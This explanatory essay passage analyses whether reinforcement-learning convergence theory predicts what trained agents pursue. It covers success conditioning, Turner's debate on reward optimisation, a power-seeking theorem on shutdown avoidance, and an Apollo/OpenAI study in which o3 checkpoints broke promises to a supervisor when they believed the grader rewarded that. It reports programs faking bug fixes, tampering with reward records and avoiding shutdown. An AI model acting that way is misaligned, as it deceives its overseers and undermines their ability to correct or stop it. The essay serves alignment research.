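Another common method samples answers, keeps the successful ones and trains the model to imitate them. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that exact success conditioning can't reduce performance. Let Q(s,a) now be the probability of eventual success after action a under the original policy π₀, and V(s) its average over π₀'s actions. By Bayes' rule, the actions in successful runs follow the policy

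π₊(a|s) = π₀(a|s) Q(s,a) / V(s)

If the program takes one action from π₊ and then returns to π₀, its chance of success is the average of Q², divided by V(s). The average of a square is never below the square of the average, so this chance is at least V(s). This holds in every state, so by the policy improvement theorem π₊ is at least as good as π₀ everywhere.

The gain may be tiny. If two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and π₀ chooses between them at random, one round raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%.

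"Exact" means that the trained model reproduces π₊ in every state. A table can do this with enough data, but a network may not be able to. In the two-state program with opposite logits, suppose 90% of bugs are easy, honest fixes always succeed, and gaming succeeds 20% of the time. If the program starts out equally likely to be honest or to game in both states, exact conditioning makes it honest 83% of the time in each state and raises the success rate from 60% to 87%. The best fit the shared parameter allows is honest 77% of the time on easy bugs but only 23% on hard ones. Success on hard bugs falls from 60% to 39%, even though all the training examples came from successful runs.

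Russo also bounds the effect of an imperfect fit. The average success rate differs from that of π₊ by at most √(MΔ/2), where Δ is the extra prediction loss on successful runs and M measures how far the states in those runs differ from the ones π₊ would visit. In this example M = 1 and Δ ≈ 0.093, so the average success rate must be at least 65%, and it is actually 77%. The bound therefore correctly implies a better average, even though the program gets worse at hard bugs.

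Exact conditioning doesn't protect against a bad definition of success either. Suppose a program fakes half of its fixes, and the tests pass every fake but only half of the honest fixes. After one exact round of conditioning on passing the tests, the program fakes two thirds of the time. Russo shows that conditioning on a proxy lowers the true advantage in any state where the actions' proxy and true advantages are negatively correlated.

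### Changes on questions outside the training data

In the refusal experiments, Razin and colleagues held out 15% of the prompts, and refusal rates on these fell about as much as on the training prompts. A tabular policy would have left the answers to unseen prompts unchanged, so the drop must have come through shared parameters. But all the prompts came from one benchmark of unsafe requests, so the result shows only that the effects of training spread between similar prompts.

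In a wider comparison, Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions with ten options each. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Subject | Before training | After DPO | After AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 25.4 | 27.1 | 39.3 |
| Engineering | 10.2 | 17.8 | 32.2 |
| Chemistry | 10.4 | 16.3 | 26.8 |
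| Biology | 55.9 | 52.4 | 75.1 |
| Law | 27.3 | 23.6 | 34.5 |
| History | 38.1 | 32.6 | 47.4 |

DPO raised overall accuracy but lowered it in five of the ten subjects listed. AuxDPO, with the same starting network and data, raised accuracy in all ten, so whether the spread of updates across subjects helps or harms a given subject also depends on the loss function.

The comparison doesn't show which training examples caused the losses in law or history, or whether their gradients conflicted with those for engineering. Both experiments also used preference data rather than a reward the model could game, so they can't show whether a model that learns to game one task will game others.

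## Does the missing guarantee tell us what trained agents will pursue?

Suppose the bug-fixing program could reach a state where it can edit the record of its own rewards, and that editing the record yields more reward than any legitimate work. A tabular learner that met the conditions of the convergence theorems would learn to edit the record. Some researchers expect capable agents to pursue reward itself in this way. Others reply that the theorems don't apply to realistic agents and so can't support that expectation.

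### Turner's argument from exploration

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, defends the second view. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. He argues that deep reinforcement learning won't generally produce such agents, because a reward only strengthens the computations that led to it. If a robot earns reward for putting trash in a bin, training strengthens its routines for spotting and picking up trash. Training is most likely to strengthen computations about reward itself if they already influence what the robot does.

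Turner then considers the convergence theorems. Suppose a drug on the other side of the world would be extremely rewarding. Value iteration would pass its high value back from state to state until the agent's best action was to travel there. But an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself, so Turner expects real agents won't explore this way and won't try tampering with their rewards either. He concludes that the theorems don't apply "even in spirit".

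He therefore relies mainly on the condition that a Q-learner must keep trying every action in every state, and only secondarily on limits of representation. His passage on convergence doesn't mention parameter sharing, although in a later comment he calls the focus on optimal policies a leftover from tabular methods on tiny problems.

The drug example doesn't quite fit this argument, because value iteration plans from known rewards and transitions and would find the drug without trying it. The exploration argument applies to agents that learn only from experience. In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which don't plan with a model of the environment.

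Parameter sharing weakens the exploration argument, because updates from other situations can change what a network does at a reward record it has never reached. Oliver Sourbut notes in the discussion below Turner's essay that training can reinforce an untried action only as a side effect of generalization. That side effect could make tampering more or less likely.

### How strongly does training select for pursuing reward?

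Paul Christiano replied to Turner that gradient descent usually finds policies that earn a lot of reward, whether or not a theorem applies. He argued that a system that understands the world well will tend to score higher by choosing the actions it expects to earn reward than by trying to complete the task. Christiano doubts that incomplete exploration would prevent this, because that would require a reward that matches task completion perfectly in practice.

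Turner had anticipated an argument from selection in the essay. He points out that evolution selected humans for genetic fitness but did not produce humans who pursue it above all. Selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

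That second point depends on reward matching the other goal perfectly during training. In the same discussion, Lukas Finnveden argues that an agent is less likely to settle on another goal if reward always differs slightly from it. Steve Byrnes answers that other influences on training, such as regularization, could still favour a policy that earns slightly less reward.

A constructed example shows how both sides could be right. Suppose the tests are faulty for 2% of bugs, where they reject the correct fix and accept a wrong one. A program that aims to pass the tests earns 1 on every bug, while one that aims to fix the bug earns 0.98 on average. If the program aims at the tests with probability p = σ(z), then

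J = 0.98 + 0.02p, with slope 0.02p(1 − p) with respect to z

The slope is positive whenever p is strictly between 0 and 1, so training makes the program more likely to aim at the tests, as Christiano's argument implies. But the slope is 0.005 at p = 0.5 and only 0.00002 at p = 0.001. With small steps, p takes about 76 times as long to reach 0.5 from 0.001 as from 0.1. If the program never aims at the tests, training on these rewards can't make it start. Turner similarly argues in the comments that simpler habits that already earn the reward can leave little gradient for anything else.

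What the trained program pursues therefore depends a lot on how often it already aims at reward when training starts. A language model has usually been trained on text about tests, graders and rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so the chance that it already aims at reward may not be tiny. Turner said in 2022 that he had not yet analysed how pretraining affects this argument.

A theorem's prediction can also hold when its conditions fail. DQN met none of the tabular conditions and still learned to score well on many Atari games. Designers use deep reinforcement learning because it often produces agents that earn high reward. But agents with many different goals could score well during training, so this success doesn't show that the agents were pursuing reward itself.

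### A model-free method can train a network that plans

Even if we restrict the argument to model-free training, we don't know what the trained network computes. Suppose one of two buttons gives a reward of 1 and the other gives nothing, and the buttons have a 5% chance of swapping rewards before each press. A network without memory averages 0.5 per press, whatever probabilities it assigns to the two buttons. A network that receives its last press and last reward as inputs can repeat a press that was rewarded and switch after one that wasn't, which averages 0.95.

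A policy-gradient method can learn this rule without any model of the buttons. The trained network then switches buttons when the reward moves, even though its weights are frozen. The rule is too simple to count as planning, but the same kind of training on a harder problem could favour a network that models its environment and searches for actions that lead to reward. Such a network might predict the benefit of tampering without having tried it, in which case limited exploration would no longer protect the designer against tampering.

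The button game doesn't show that the network would tamper, because collecting the payment is the whole task in that game. Turner argues that an intelligent agent that cares about putting away trash would not press its own reward button, because it would foresee that doing so would change what it cares about. This argument assumes the agent acquired the trash goal first.

### The inference fails in both directions

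A convergence theorem guarantees that a learner will reach the optimum if certain conditions hold. When they don't hold, the learner may still reach it, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that it will or that it won't.

The two-state programs from earlier sections show that the missing guarantee doesn't by itself tell us what a trained agent will pursue. Under the same correct reward, the program gamed nearly every hard bug when its two logits had opposite signs, but became honest when they were equal. With one shared probability, it became honest even under a proxy that rewarded gaming hard bugs. The tabular guarantee was missing in all three cases, and the outcome depended on the reward and on how the states shared the parameter.

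The designer therefore can't use the dominance argument to prove that a network will stop faking fixes, but the argument's failure doesn't prove that the network will fake them. If a proof that a reward is dangerous covers only optimal policies, it also can't establish what a trained network will do.

### Power-seeking without an optimal policy

In 2021, Turner and four co-authors published a theorem about optimal policies and power. Such results show that most reward functions give an agent an incentive to keep its options open, for example by avoiding shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, cite Turner's 2022 essay to point out that these results don't immediately apply to a trained agent, which may not learn to optimize its training reward.

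Krakovna and Kramar instead assume that the agent learns some goal, represented as a reward for each state. Their training-compatible goal set contains every goal for which the agent's actions in the training states are the best available. In the video game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the set includes both reaching the coin and reaching the end. When testers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

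Now put the agent in a new state where it can shut down or carry on. Shutting down leads to a final state that it visits once. Carrying on leads to other unfamiliar states, including some it can return to forever. Let r_off be the learned reward in the shutdown state, r_on the learned reward in one of the returning states, and V the expected discounted number of visits to that state. If no reward is negative, shutting down can be optimal only if

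r_off ≥ V × r_on

If V is above 1, r_off must be larger than r_on, apart from ties at zero. If the two rewards are swapped, carrying on is worth V × r_off, which is more than shutting down is then worth. The swap affects only states the agent never visited in training, so Krakovna and Kramar count the new goal as equally compatible with training. If there are n such returning states, each goal that favours shutdown corresponds to n different goals that favour carrying on. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

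For example, suppose the agent can avoid shutdown by moving to any one of three states and staying there, with γ = 0.9. Then V = 10, and the theorem implies that avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least 75% of goals. If the four rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the actual share is much higher. Shutting down is best only if its reward is at least ten times each of the other three, which has a probability of 1 in 4,000.

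Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions they would like to see relaxed:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- That goal is a random draw from the training-compatible set.
- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- Rewards are never negative.
- The discount factor is high.
- The agent can't reach any training state from the new state.

The proof also assumes that the agent acts optimally for its learned goal in a state it has never seen, which is a strong assumption for a neural network. Swapping in a new goal can also fail if an action the agent didn't try in training would have led to the new states. Raising the reward in those states could make that action better than the one the agent took, and the new goal would then no longer fit the agent's behaviour.

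The random draw also assumes a tabular reward, because the proof gives each state its own reward and swaps two of them without changing any others. A network might instead compute its learned goal from shared parameters. Suppose the learned reward is w times some feature of the state, and training has made w positive. If the feature is 1 in the shutdown state and 0.05 in each of the three others, carrying on is worth 0.5w and shutting down is worth w, so every such goal favours shutdown. If the feature is instead 0.2 in the other states, carrying on is worth 2w, so every such goal avoids shutdown.

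Krakovna and Kramar show that an agent can seek power even if it doesn't pursue exactly its training reward. They don't establish how likely a particular network is to do so, because that depends on the goals training tends to produce.

### Which observations would separate the positions?

Good behaviour in training is weak evidence about what an agent pursues. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) points out that whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves identically to one that pursues the intended goal.

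Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separate the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They train two copies of the same model on synthetic documents with opposite claims. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. They use training documents because a capable model might disbelieve such claims in a prompt or recognize them as a test.

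They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The models were checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run focused on capabilities, without safety training. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Told the grader rewards task completion | Told the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
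| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint mostly did what it believed the grader rewarded. A model that valued only finishing the task would have broken its promise about equally often under both beliefs, and one that followed its developers' wishes would have shown the opposite pattern from the checkpoint's. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training, although the strength of the trend varied.

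These results count against the view that reinforcement learning leaves a model indifferent to how it is graded. They don't show that the late checkpoint is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because nobody offered it reward for leaving the task undone. Højmark and colleagues' definition also covers models that seek the grader's approval as a means to another end. *Fitness-Seekers*, a post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, adds that related goals can be equally hard to tell apart. An agent that optimizes the return on a single action may usually behave like one that optimizes reward over a whole episode, but be less likely to try to take over.

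Other experiments could test the competing explanations more directly. To test Christiano's argument, researchers could train copies of a model with faulty tests for 0%, 2% or 10% of bugs and measure how far each copy follows the grader on new tasks. If copies trained with more faulty tests follow the grader more, small mismatches between reward and task are enough to affect what a model pursues.

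To separate the effects of exploration and parameter sharing, researchers could train a tabular learner and a neural network in a small environment where the reward can be tampered with. They could set how often each learner tries tampering, from never in some runs to frequently in others. If exploration is the main barrier, both should learn to tamper once they have tried it often enough. If the network starts tampering without having tried it, or keeps avoiding it when the tabular learner does not, parameter sharing is the likelier cause.

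To apply the power-seeking result to trained agents, we would need to know the distribution of goals they learn. Researchers could train many copies of an agent from different random starting weights and offer each one a shutdown choice unlike anything in training. If training picked at random among the goals compatible with it, nearly all the copies would avoid shutdown when there are many states they could return to. If most copies accepted shutdown in one new environment but refused it in another with just as many such states, the random-draw assumption would describe training poorly.
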